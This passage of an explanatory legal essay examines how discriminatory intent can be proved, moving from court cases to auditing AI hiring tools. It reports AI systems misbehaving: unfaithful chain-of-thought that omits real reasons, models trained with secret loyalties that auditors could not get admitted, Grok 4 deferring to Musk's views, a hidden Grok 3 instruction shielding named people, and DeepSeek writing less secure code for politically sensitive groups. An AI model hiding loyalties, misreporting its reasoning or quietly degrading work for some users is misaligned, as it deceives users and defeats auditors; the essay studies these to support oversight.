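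But those were people federal prosecutors had already chosen to charge. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, wrote that such figures were entirely consistent with selective prosecution. He noted that 65 percent of people who had used crack were white, compared with 4 percent of federal crack-trafficking offenders in 1993. His baseline is doubtful too, because users are not necessarily dealers, and the prosecutors' files might have provided a better one.

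Critics call the threshold circular, since the best evidence about the people prosecutors didn't charge is in files that defendants can't see. The majority replied that the requirement was not impossible to meet and cited *Yick Wo*. But the comparators in that case were about eighty laundries operating openly in wooden buildings, which are much easier to find than drug dealers who were never charged.

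The majority also suggested looking for white dealers who were charged in state court and whom federal officers had known about. State court records might supply the names, so defendants could get some of the evidence without the government's files, but those records won't necessarily show what federal officers knew. One defense lawyer swore that many people who were not Black faced crack charges in state court, but the majority dismissed this as anecdotal.

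Stevens agreed that the defendants had no right to the files. But he thought the judge could still demand some explanation, especially because the government had listed more than 3,500 federal drug defendants without identifying a single white person it had charged over crack. That demand seems reasonable, since prosecutors could have described their charging criteria without opening every file.

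The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same threshold to death-penalty charges in 2002. In *Prosecutorial Discretion and Its Constitutional Limits*, Zagel defends judicial restraint, noting that the selective-prosecution defense almost never succeeded even before *Armstrong* and that there is little evidence of widespread abuse. But if almost no defendant can see the prosecutors' files, there would be little evidence of abuse even if it were widespread.

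Some courts have limited the *Armstrong* rule. Federal agents in Chicago ran stings, inviting suspects to rob drug houses that did not exist. Defendants counted 94 people charged in 20 such cases, 75 of them Black. In *United States v. Paul Davis, Jr* (2015), the Seventh Circuit held that *Armstrong* protects prosecutors' choices but not agents' choices of targets, since agents regularly testify and have their honesty challenged in court. The court still found that the trial judge had demanded far too much, including "all documents" on how the agencies prevented bias. It told him to start with limited questions to the agents. If the answers were suspicious, he could examine the agencies' criteria in confidence, and widen the inquiry only if that gave him reason to.

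### Secrecy and the benefit of the doubt

*Danfoss* and *Armstrong* concern different kinds of cases, and the European rules on the burden of proof don't apply to criminal trials. Criminal trials call for more caution because a guilty defendant has a strong incentive to accuse the prosecutor, since a successful accusation might set him free.

Even so, the majority in *Armstrong* was wrong to reason that because a claim should be hard to prove, the evidence for it should be hard to obtain. A false accusation does far less harm when it leads only to disclosure. In the earlier example of 1,000 employers, a statistical test flagged 50 that discriminated and about 48 that did not. If flagged employers only have to produce their records, the 48 lose some time and confidentiality. If they have to prove their innocence, any of the 48 with poor records may lose in court. It makes sense to require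 less evidence for disclosure, as in *Singh*, than for shifting the burden of persuasion.

The rules also affect which records people keep. Under *Danfoss*, an employer that writes down its criteria and follows them can avoid the burden of proof or meet it easily. A prosecutor's office loses nothing under *Armstrong* by keeping no notes on the people it decides not to charge. But a burden on employers gives dishonest ones a reason to fake records, as Chicago's officials did with their interview scores. Courts would still have to test employers' explanations.

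Trade secrets make disclosure harder. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to refuse loans on its website. A rejected customer can't see why the bank refused her or whether it refuses more women than men, and the bank may say that its method is secret. A judge could examine the method in confidence, as the Seventh Circuit suggested. Under the reasoning in *Danfoss*, the bank could instead keep its formula secret but would have to prove that it doesn't discriminate. It could do so by showing that men and women with similar incomes and debts get loans at the same rate.

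Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that even the experts who build such a system may not know how it will behave in use. A bank might then have to explain decisions it doesn't understand. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the bank chose the system and can run thousands of test applications through it at little cost, while the customer knows only the outcome of their own application.

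## Can an AI system have biased intent in the legal sense?

Suppose the delivery company replaces its manager with an AI model, bought from a software vendor, that reads two applications and recommends one. After a year, the model has recommended the man in 240 of 300 close calls between a man and a woman. The rejected women sue for disparate treatment, which requires proof of intent. The company answers that nobody there wanted fewer women and that software has no intentions.

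That answer mixes up questions a court would have to separate. One is whether somebody at the company or the vendor meant the model to favor men. Another is whether the recommendation depends on sex, so that changing "Mary" to "Mark" changes the result. A third is whether that dependence is an accident of training. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. If the examples are past hiring decisions and most of the people hired were men, the model may learn to rate men higher without anyone intending it.

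| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person mean the model to favor someone? | Messages, hidden instructions, training data chosen for that purpose | That person's employer, for disparate treatment |
| Does the decision depend on the trait or faction? | Tests that change only the trait or faction | The company using the model and perhaps the vendor, though courts have not settled whether this alone is disparate treatment |
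| Did the tilt arise by accident? | Training records that show its source, and no sign that anyone wanted it | The company and perhaps the vendor, but only where the law allows disparate impact claims |

Even among people, it is hard to decide whose intent matters, because so many of them contribute to a model. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* asks whether it is the intent of the people whose past decisions became the training data, the developers who chose the data and tested the system, or the users. *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) helps narrow the list. A hospital dismissed Vincent Staub, a technician and army reservist, after complaints from supervisors who were hostile to his military service. The executive who dismissed him did not share their hostility. The Supreme Court held that the hospital was still liable if a supervisor had acted out of that hostility, had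 intended to get Staub dismissed, and had been a proximate cause of his dismissal.

An engineer who picks training examples so that the model will reject women is in the same position as Staub's supervisors. A manager who rejected women in 2015 may have been biased against them, but he is in a different position because he didn't mean to affect applicants whom a model would evaluate years later.

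Someone who merely notices that a system is biased doesn't have the required intent either. In 2015 Amazon discovered that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but never used was marking women down. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that if Amazon had used the tool, an employee's knowledge of the bias would not have made the bias intentional, which follows from *Feeney*. That knowledge would have helped an impact claim, because correcting the algorithm was an obvious alternative.

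### An age limit written in code

Intent is much easier to find in a rule that somebody wrote. The iTutorGroup companies hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the EEOC sued them for age discrimination, alleging that they had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the agency, the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. When one of them applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, iTutorGroup offered her an interview. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

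The software's "intent" was never an issue, because somebody had to choose the age cutoffs of 55 and 60. Such a rule is a company policy written in code. Saying that it had nothing against older people would not have helped the company either. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that a policy that openly classifies people by sex is disparate treatment, even if the motive is kind.

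A learned model's preference is spread over many weights rather than written as an explicit rule such as "reject women", and it may work through proxies such as the name of a college or a gap in employment. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives an example that shows why examining the weights might not settle whether there was biased intent. A gambler secretly plays with a die weighted to land on six. A class makes an identical die for a challenge in which the teacher rewards sixes and allows any creative solution. Someone who examined the two dice would find no difference, because the wrong lies in the gambler's purpose and in hiding the weighting from the other players.

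Some models fall between these extremes. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people would apply disparate treatment law to any algorithm that takes a protected characteristic as an input. This seems right when a developer knowingly supplies the characteristic and the decision depends on it, since that is close to the policy in *Johnson Controls*. The federal government went further in 2022, when it accused Meta of intentional race discrimination in designing and using machine-learning tools that decided who saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm that corrected the results, so no court ruled on whether this counted as intent.

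### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on a machine-learning system is still undecided. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software for job applications, rather than the employers that used it. Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, and his finance degree is from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

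In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) rejects this argument because awareness of a policy's effects is not intent. Lin allowed Mobley to ask to restore the claims if Workday's records revealed a discriminatory purpose.

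The judge let the disparate impact claims proceed. She compared Mobley's record to a hundred qualified applicants with his characteristics all being rejected by one employer, and cited the missing line drivers in *Teamsters*. The comparison is good enough for a complaint but would be weak proof at trial. If an unbiased system gives a qualified applicant a 5 percent chance of getting through each time, about one in 170 such applicants will be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance is 2 percent, more than one in eight will be. The rejections may also not be independent. Software that misreads one line of a résumé may misread it a hundred times, so a long run of rejections points to a common cause but doesn't show that the cause is race.

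Workday argued that it only sold software and was not an employer. But Title VII also covers an employer's "agent", and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers let its tools reject or recommend applicants. A spreadsheet maker is not an agent if an employer uses its program to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing the criterion. By that reasoning, if an employer wrote a rule like iTutorGroup's in someone else's software, only the employer would be liable.

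At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a vendor that sells employers a tool which, unknown to them, screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin concluded that unless the vendor could be liable as their agent, nobody would be. This is the closest an American court has come to the problem of a model with a hidden purpose. Lin's answer was to hold the vendor responsible, since it knew what the tool did.

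In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In March 2026 she held that the age discrimination statute lets job applicants as well as employees bring impact claims, as HR Dive reported.

On June 22, 2026, she ruled on a complaint that now had four plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools at its headquarters there. The law can therefore protect applicants who live in other states. She also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, holding that under California law a vendor is responsible for its own conduct.

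One plaintiff may now argue that Workday's tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Judge Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck a theory about how Workday screens applicants for its own jobs, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either. These rulings did not restore the intent claims.

Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim. The plaintiffs then asked to represent nationwide classes, and a hearing is scheduled for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim, which more than 15,000 people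 have joined.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday as saying it "made none of the decisions". Workday also says that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. This resembles Wal-Mart's defense that its managers decided separately. A scoring program that many employers share is better "glue" than a corporate culture, because it can apply the same learned preference everywhere. But the plaintiffs will have to show that each feature does this, even when customers configure it differently.

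### Laws that turn on intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, distinguishes between intent and impact. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the act, "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate".

The act says only that a disparity is not enough "by itself", so a disparity can still count as evidence alongside emails, odd training choices or a refusal to fix the problem, as it does under *Arlington Heights*. But the act appears to rule out what *Hazelwood* allows in employment cases, where a gross disparity alone may establish a prima facie case of intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general can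 demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data and known limitations, which a rejected applicant could not get under this law.

The act does little about bias for or against factions. Its protected classes are those in existing civil rights laws, which usually don't include political parties. Another provision forbids building or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. A developer who wanted to help a party and also make money might not violate it, whereas under *Feeney* the forbidden aim need only be one reason among several.

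In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

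This rule depends on both intent and secrecy. A model that leans left because its training text did would not clearly violate it, though the order also requires, in general terms, that models be neutral and nonpartisan. A developer who tells users about a model's political slant may still comply. The order's example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", comes from one side of American politics, so an agency could enforce the neutrality rule in a partisan way.

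The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. It requires agencies to put the two principles into their contracts for language models and to obtain basic documentation, including a summary of how the model works and a way for users to report bad outputs. It discourages agencies from demanding model weights. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract for a violation, the vendor may have to pay the cost of removing the model.

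These duties bind a vendor through its contract, so they don't cover a model sold only to the public. They also concern only ideology. A model that quietly steered federal buyers toward its developer's own products would serve a faction without expressing any ideological judgment, so the agency would have to rely on other procurement rules.

### Secret loyalties and Grok 4

Steering of that kind could result from a secret loyalty, an undisclosed orientation deliberately put into an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls that actor the "principal" and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. A preference that the developer publishes in the model's specification is not a secret loyalty, because customers and regulators can object to it. A harmful tendency that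 emerges from training and serves nobody in particular is not one either.

The definition combines the first two questions in the table. Somebody must have meant the model to serve the principal, and the model's conduct must depend on the principal's interests. A tilt can establish that dependence without establishing that anyone intended it, as happened with Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

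Within days, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The steps on Willison's screen included a search of X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts about the conflict. The model then answered "Israel".

Some users suspected that xAI had built in this deference, but xAI said it came from the model's reasoning. When asked for its opinion, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with them. xAI changed the model's instructions to require answers based on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

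Willison had reached a similar explanation before xAI published its own. The instructions he obtained from the model didn't mention Musk's views, and they called for sources from all sides on controversial subjects. An explicit order to consult Musk is therefore unlikely. Training could still have influenced the behavior, but outsiders never saw the training records. The search history proves that Grok 4 gave Musk's opinions special weight, but not that anybody wanted it to.

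### Records and hidden instructions

A case earlier the same year was easier to resolve because someone had written the preference down. In February 2025, users found that the hidden instructions for Grok 3 told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. Whoever wrote the line plainly meant to protect two named people. The remaining dispute was about who had authorized it, and courts routinely answer such questions with messages, access logs and testimony.

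Hidden instructions are the best direct evidence because they usually show, in ordinary language, what their author wanted. But an investigator needs every version, since a developer can delete a line in seconds or add one only for some users.

Training records can reveal a purpose too. They may show that a developer rewarded answers favorable to one company, or wrote thousands of examples praising a candidate. But training data, unlike an instruction, may look innocent. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model, built from the same starting point and trained on those lists, developed a much stronger preference for owls, even though the researchers had filtered the lists and none mentioned owls. An auditor who read every list would have found only numbers, and would have learned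 far more from a record of where the lists came from.

Plaintiffs may not get such records. Cen and colleagues note that developers often withhold models and training data as trade secrets, and that the problem is worse when the developer isn't a party to the suit. In Workday's case, a magistrate judge ruled on May 29, 2026, that the company could keep its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. But the judge ordered Workday to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire, so the reports might show what it knew about disparities.

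The ruling follows ordinary privilege law, but it gives companies a reason to route bias tests through lawyers. A company could then learn that its model disfavors a group, while the group couldn't use the company's results to prove it. Plaintiffs can still run their own tests if they can get access to the model.

### The model's stated reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments have found that this text often leaves out factors that affected the decision. If the text were reliable, investigators would have a record of every deliberation, which they never had for the delivery manager.

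Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its stated reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

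Another 2025 experiment resembles the test for reasons that change sides. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger, longer or later than another, and then asked the reverse. The models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13 percent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

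*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin et al., 2026) examines model decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Its automated method varies one feature of an application at a time and flags any feature that changes the model's decisions but is missing from the reasons the model gives. The method found known biases, such as those about sex and race, and others that nobody had specified in advance, including one about how formally an applicant wrote.

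If a model's stated reasoning doesn't mention a faction, that is only weak evidence that the faction didn't influence its recommendation. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a recommendation did or didn't depend on a faction, and that a model mentions the faction 25 percent of the time when it matters. If the reasoning doesn't mention the faction, the probability of dependence falls only from 50 percent to 43 percent. Ten recommendations without a mention would reduce it to about 5 percent if a biased model's omissions were independent. They probably aren't, because a model trained to conceal a loyalty may leave it out every time. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger put narrow secret loyalties into small open models in 2026, and auditors who questioned the models directly never got an admission.

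An explicit mention is much stronger evidence. If a model writes that it will rank a supplier lower because the supplier competes with its developer, the text is comparable to the email about "leftist commentary" in the Honors Program. It still needs checking, because a model can give a false account of its reasons, and a model that mentions a faction may then disregard it. An investigator can check by deleting the competitor's name and seeing whether the ranking changes. Grok 4's searches were better evidence than its words because they were actions it had taken.

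### Should a model's own intent count?

Many scholars would say that an AI model has no intent. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, write that AI systems lack intent to discriminate, and that the intent standard becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent" when courts apply it to them. They also doubt that a developer's or user's intent can be proved, because complex systems are hard to explain in terms that would support an inference about a person. They would strengthen disparate impact law instead. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, discussed in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, would use negligence or strict liability, depending on the risk.

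Their doubt about developers' intent goes too far. A prompt that names two politicians is good evidence of a human purpose, no matter how hard the model's weights are to interpret. Their point is much stronger when the bias is accidental, because then there is no purpose to find.

Others think courts could attribute intent to a model without deciding whether it has a mind. Cen and colleagues report that some have begun to consider disparate treatment claims against reasoning models that seem to state an intent. Given the experiments above, such statements are a poor basis for a claim on their own, because a model could avoid liability by not stating the intent.

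A behavioral definition is more promising. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues propose, roughly, that a system intends an outcome if that outcome was a sufficient reason for its choice. Suppose a purchasing assistant recommends a supplier that belongs to its developer. The investigator tells it that this supplier will receive the same payment whichever supplier the buyer picks. If the assistant now recommends a cheaper rival, the payment was probably its reason for the first choice. If it still recommends the developer's supplier, it may rate those goods more highly or just have a habit of naming that company. The test resembles the distinction between "because of" and "in spite of" in *Feeney*, and it doesn't rely on the model's explanation.

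British law avoids much of the problem because direct discrimination does not require an intent to discriminate. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free, which at the time meant women from 60 and men from 65. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some learned systems can discriminate directly in the same sense. On this view, a court can decide whether the treatment depended on sex without looking for a purpose inside the software.

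American courts could partly address this problem by treating a model as they treat a manager. If the delivery manager rejects women because of their sex, the company is liable even if its directors knew nothing about it. If a model takes over his job and does the same, the company can argue that no human intended it. If courts accepted that argument, a company could avoid a disparate treatment claim by replacing a biased manager with an equally biased model, and applicants would be no better off. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible when tests show that its model's decisions depend on sex.

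The main objection is that the company would then be liable for intentional discrimination when the bias was an accident of training. Title VII already allows disparate impact claims, without punitive damages, for harm that nobody intended. A court could answer the objection by ordering the company to fix the model and pay lost wages, and reserving punitive damages for cases where a person wanted the bias or knew about it and kept using the model. Under *Feeney*, though, an American court probably could not call the accidental case disparate treatment unless Congress changed the statute.

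## How would a pattern case against an AI system work?

Investigators could adapt the method of pattern cases to an AI system they suspect of favoring a faction. This is a proposal, not existing law, and a court might reject parts of it. They would first decide what the model must be neutral about, then choose a baseline, give the model matched pairs of cases, ask its developer for innocent explanations, and review its past decisions.

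Suppose the county road department uses an AI model to decide which applicants for driving jobs get an interview. Supporters of party B suspect that the model favors supporters of party A.

### Fixing the question in advance

The investigators first identify the duty of neutrality, which for the county comes from the First Amendment. For a chatbot that the public uses, the only source may be the developer's own promises. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) collects several of these. Under OpenAI's published rules, its assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and under Anthropic's, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people. Such promises give the investigators a standard that the developer has accepted, whether or not a user could legally enforce them.

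They also need to choose one kind of decision. A tilt will mostly affect close calls, so including easy cases makes it look smaller. If 400 of the department's 4,000 applications are close calls, a tilt of 7 percentage points among those is only 0.7 points overall. To find the close calls, the investigators might show the applications, without party labels, to several experienced recruiters and keep those they disagree on.

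Finally, before testing, they write down the suspected faction, the number of cases and the result that would count as a tilt. Otherwise they could test several factions and report whichever result looked worst. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) took this precaution in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, which tested whether AI fact-checkers treat a claim as more doubtful if the person posting it has a low-status job. Before each run, they saved their dated decision rules in a tamper-evident file.

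### The matched-pair calculation

The investigators give the model each of the 400 applications twice, in separate sessions. The two versions differ only in whether the applicant volunteered for party A's last campaign or party B's.

If the model is not biased toward either party, any changes in its answer should favor A about as often as they favor B. This baseline avoids most of the *Hazelwood* dispute over which pool of candidates to count, because the two versions have the same qualifications.

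| | Party B version gets an interview | Party B version is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Party A version gets an interview | 190 | 44 |
| Party A version is rejected | 16 | 150 |

The answer is the same for both versions in 340 pairs, which therefore reveal nothing about the direction of any bias. In the other 60 pairs, the answer favors A 44 times and B 16 times. With an indifferent model, each of these 60 changes is like a coin toss, so the expected number for A is 30 and the standard deviation is √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9. The actual number is 14 higher. Statisticians call this McNemar's test and usually write it in a shorter form:

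(44 − 16) / √60 ≈ 3.6 standard deviations

A model with no tilt would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 2,500 tests. The net tilt here is (44 − 16) / 400, or 7 percentage points. Applicants get an interview 58.5 percent of the time with the party A label and 51.5 percent with the party B label. Allowing for chance, the true tilt is probably between 3 and 11 points.

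The 60 changes would be evidence of bias only because of their direction, since many models give different answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent for clinical care changed its decision in 8.7 percent of reruns of the same prompt. At that rate, chance alone would change about 35 of 400 answers. Such changes should favor the parties equally, so they are more likely to hide a tilt toward one party than to create one. The investigators should still rerun unchanged applications to measure how often the model's answers change by chance.

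The formula also assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. Suppose the investigators wrote only 40 applications and made ten slightly different versions of each. If the results within each set of ten have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as the formula assumes. The result then falls from 3.6 standard deviations to about 2.2, which chance would produce about once in 30 tests.

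### Fifty possible beneficiaries

The applicants named party A before the test. Investigators without a specific suspicion might test 50 parties, companies, governments and politicians. They would then need a stricter threshold, as with the delivery company's 20 depots, because at the usual 5 percent a neutral model would have a 92 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.1 percent. The smallest split that would meet it is 44 to 16.

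Swaps that involve other factions help show what the model is responding to. If the model treats A better than C and D by similar margins, and treats B, C and D alike, it favors A. If it treats A, C and D alike but treats B worse than all three, it disfavors B, which is a different accusation. Comparing A with no label is less useful. AlDahoul and Zaki found that three families of models judged posts false less often when the poster was labeled a Democrat than when there was no label, but they thought the models might have been reacting to the poster's openness rather than to the party.

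If the model compares two applicants side by side, the investigators must also test each pair in reverse order. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between pairs of people for benefits such as promotions and loans, and the models picked the first person listed 57.2 percent of the time. If party A's supporter always came first, a model with no political bias could appear to favor A.

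AlDahoul and Zaki swapped the poster's star sign to measure how much models react to irrelevant details. In their earlier tests, training had changed one model's reaction to a favorite-color emoji as much as its reaction to a person's job.

Other changes, such as adding a suspended driving license to an application, should affect the model's decision. If even that has no effect, the test can't show that the model is unbiased. AlDahoul and Zaki told models that the person posting a claim had made two false claims before, and the true-or-false verdicts of three of the seven commercial models barely changed. The same models' answers did change when they were asked for a rating from 0 to 100, so the ratings were a better measure.

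Investigators can also plant a bias of known size and check whether their method finds it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did this with rankings of emergency patients. The method recovered a planted disparity of 0.5 standard deviations almost exactly, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.1 from chance.

### How likely is a tilt after a positive result?

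As with employers, how much a positive result proves depends on how common bias is. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is biased toward the named faction, that the test catches 80 percent of those models, and that it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are biased, and the test catches 80 of them. It also flags about 10 of the 9,900 neutral ones. A model that tests positive therefore has about an 89 percent chance (80/90) of being biased.

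Nobody knows what share of models are tilted. If it were 1 in 1,000, the same positive result would mean only a 44 percent probability that the model is tilted.

The 89 percent figure also applies only if the investigators chose the faction in advance. If they try 50 factions at the 0.1 percent threshold, they will wrongly flag almost 5 percent of neutral models, or about 483 of the 9,900. The probability that a flagged model is tilted then falls to about 14 percent. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5 percent, but that is still far too high when real tilts are rare. Investigators can solve this by using the search only to identify a suspected faction, then testing that faction again with new applications. AlDahoul and Zaki similarly confirmed their main finding on 400 claims they had not used to discover it.

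A second test protects against a chance result, but it won't correct a flaw in the test's design. If the party B label suggests something relevant to driving, the second test will repeat the mistake. Even a correct finding shows only that the model favors party A, not that anyone intended it to.

### Asking for innocent explanations

The developer should then get a chance to explain the result, as the trucking company did in *Teamsters*. Because the developer has the training records and can run more tests, the reasoning in *Danfoss* supports making it prove its explanation.

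Suppose the developer answers that party B's volunteers mostly canvass on foot, while party A's drive voters to the polls. The label would then be evidence of driving experience. The investigators can test this explanation by stating in both versions that the applicant drove a minibus for the campaign. If the tilt disappears, the explanation was probably right.

A model's bias toward its developer may come from the instructions it is given. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a particular company's assistant, and the models then preferred that company. A chatbot told that OpenAI made it might favor OpenAI for this reason alone. The investigators can test this by giving the model another identity and checking whether its preference changes to match. If it does, the bias can be explained without anyone having trained the model to favor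 OpenAI, although users still get slanted answers.

A tilt may also be a side effect of training for another purpose. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The researchers gave it 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail about who the code was for. The code had severe security flaws 19 percent of the time with no such detail, and 27.2 percent of the time when the researchers said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

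That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it covers about 250 responses on each side, which makes the gap only a little over two standard deviations, and the researchers tested 121 combinations of details. Better evidence is that several topics sensitive to the Chinese government, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, each led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused 45 percent of requests for Falun Gong.

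CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It considered another explanation more plausible: training the model to follow the government's line had led the model to associate the groups with bad things in general. If this is right, DeepSeek meant to influence how the model treats these subjects, but did not intend the security flaws or the harm to customers.

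### Reviewing past decisions

Matched pairs show how the model responds to invented party labels, while the department's records show whether real applicants lost interviews. Comparing how often each party's supporters got interviews raises the baseline problem again. Investigators can instead check whether the model applied each of its reasons equally to supporters of both parties, as courts do with a prosecutor's reasons for striking jurors.

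Investigators can also replay the real decisions. If the model rejected a party B supporter, they can run her application 100 times as she wrote it and 100 times with party A's name in place of party B's. If she gets an interview 10 times with the original and 80 times with the altered version, the party name almost certainly influenced how the model treated her application.

No court could replay the decisions of the delivery company's manager, so it could not tell which 20 of the 80 rejected women had lost a job because of bias. A replay of the AI system's decision works only if the department has kept the application, the instructions and the exact version of the model. A court that suspects bias should immediately order the department to preserve all three.

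### Audits of candidates and patients

Researchers have used most of these techniques, though usually to look for bias by race or sex rather than faction. Rozado, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, had language models write documents such as loan applications and employee evaluations. The 20 models then compared the documents in pairs, one labeled with a man's name and sex and the other with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped. When choosing who should receive a benefit, the models picked the woman in 56.4 percent of about 24,000 decisions. By the measure used for the road department, this is a net tilt of 12.8 percentage points.

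The tilt depended on the decision. It was absent when the benefit was medical treatment. When the models chose whom to lay off, evict or blame, they picked men only 51.3 percent of the time. The differences were tiny when the tests varied ethnicity instead of sex.

Rozado acknowledges that real documents may contain signals that synthetic ones lack. His figure of almost 20 standard deviations also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the decisions as independent when all 20 models judged the same 600 pairs of documents. The tilt toward women is probably still real, since most of the models showed it separately.

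Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. That gap is almost 14 standard deviations by the road department's formula, although the net preference is only 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Seven of them significantly favored Black names, by at most 3 percentage points, even after a correction for testing 14 models.

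They had used each job posting for four pairs, so they repeated the analysis with each posting as a single observation and got the same result. Their conclusion that the bias reversed between generations of models is less certain, because only one of the models is from 2023. They also required one-word answers with no written reasoning, which may not be how employers use these models.

Other audits did not detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race and sex was significant after statistical correction. Young and Matthews found no significant difference in 1,386 comparisons of how models would treat pain in patients of different races and sexes.

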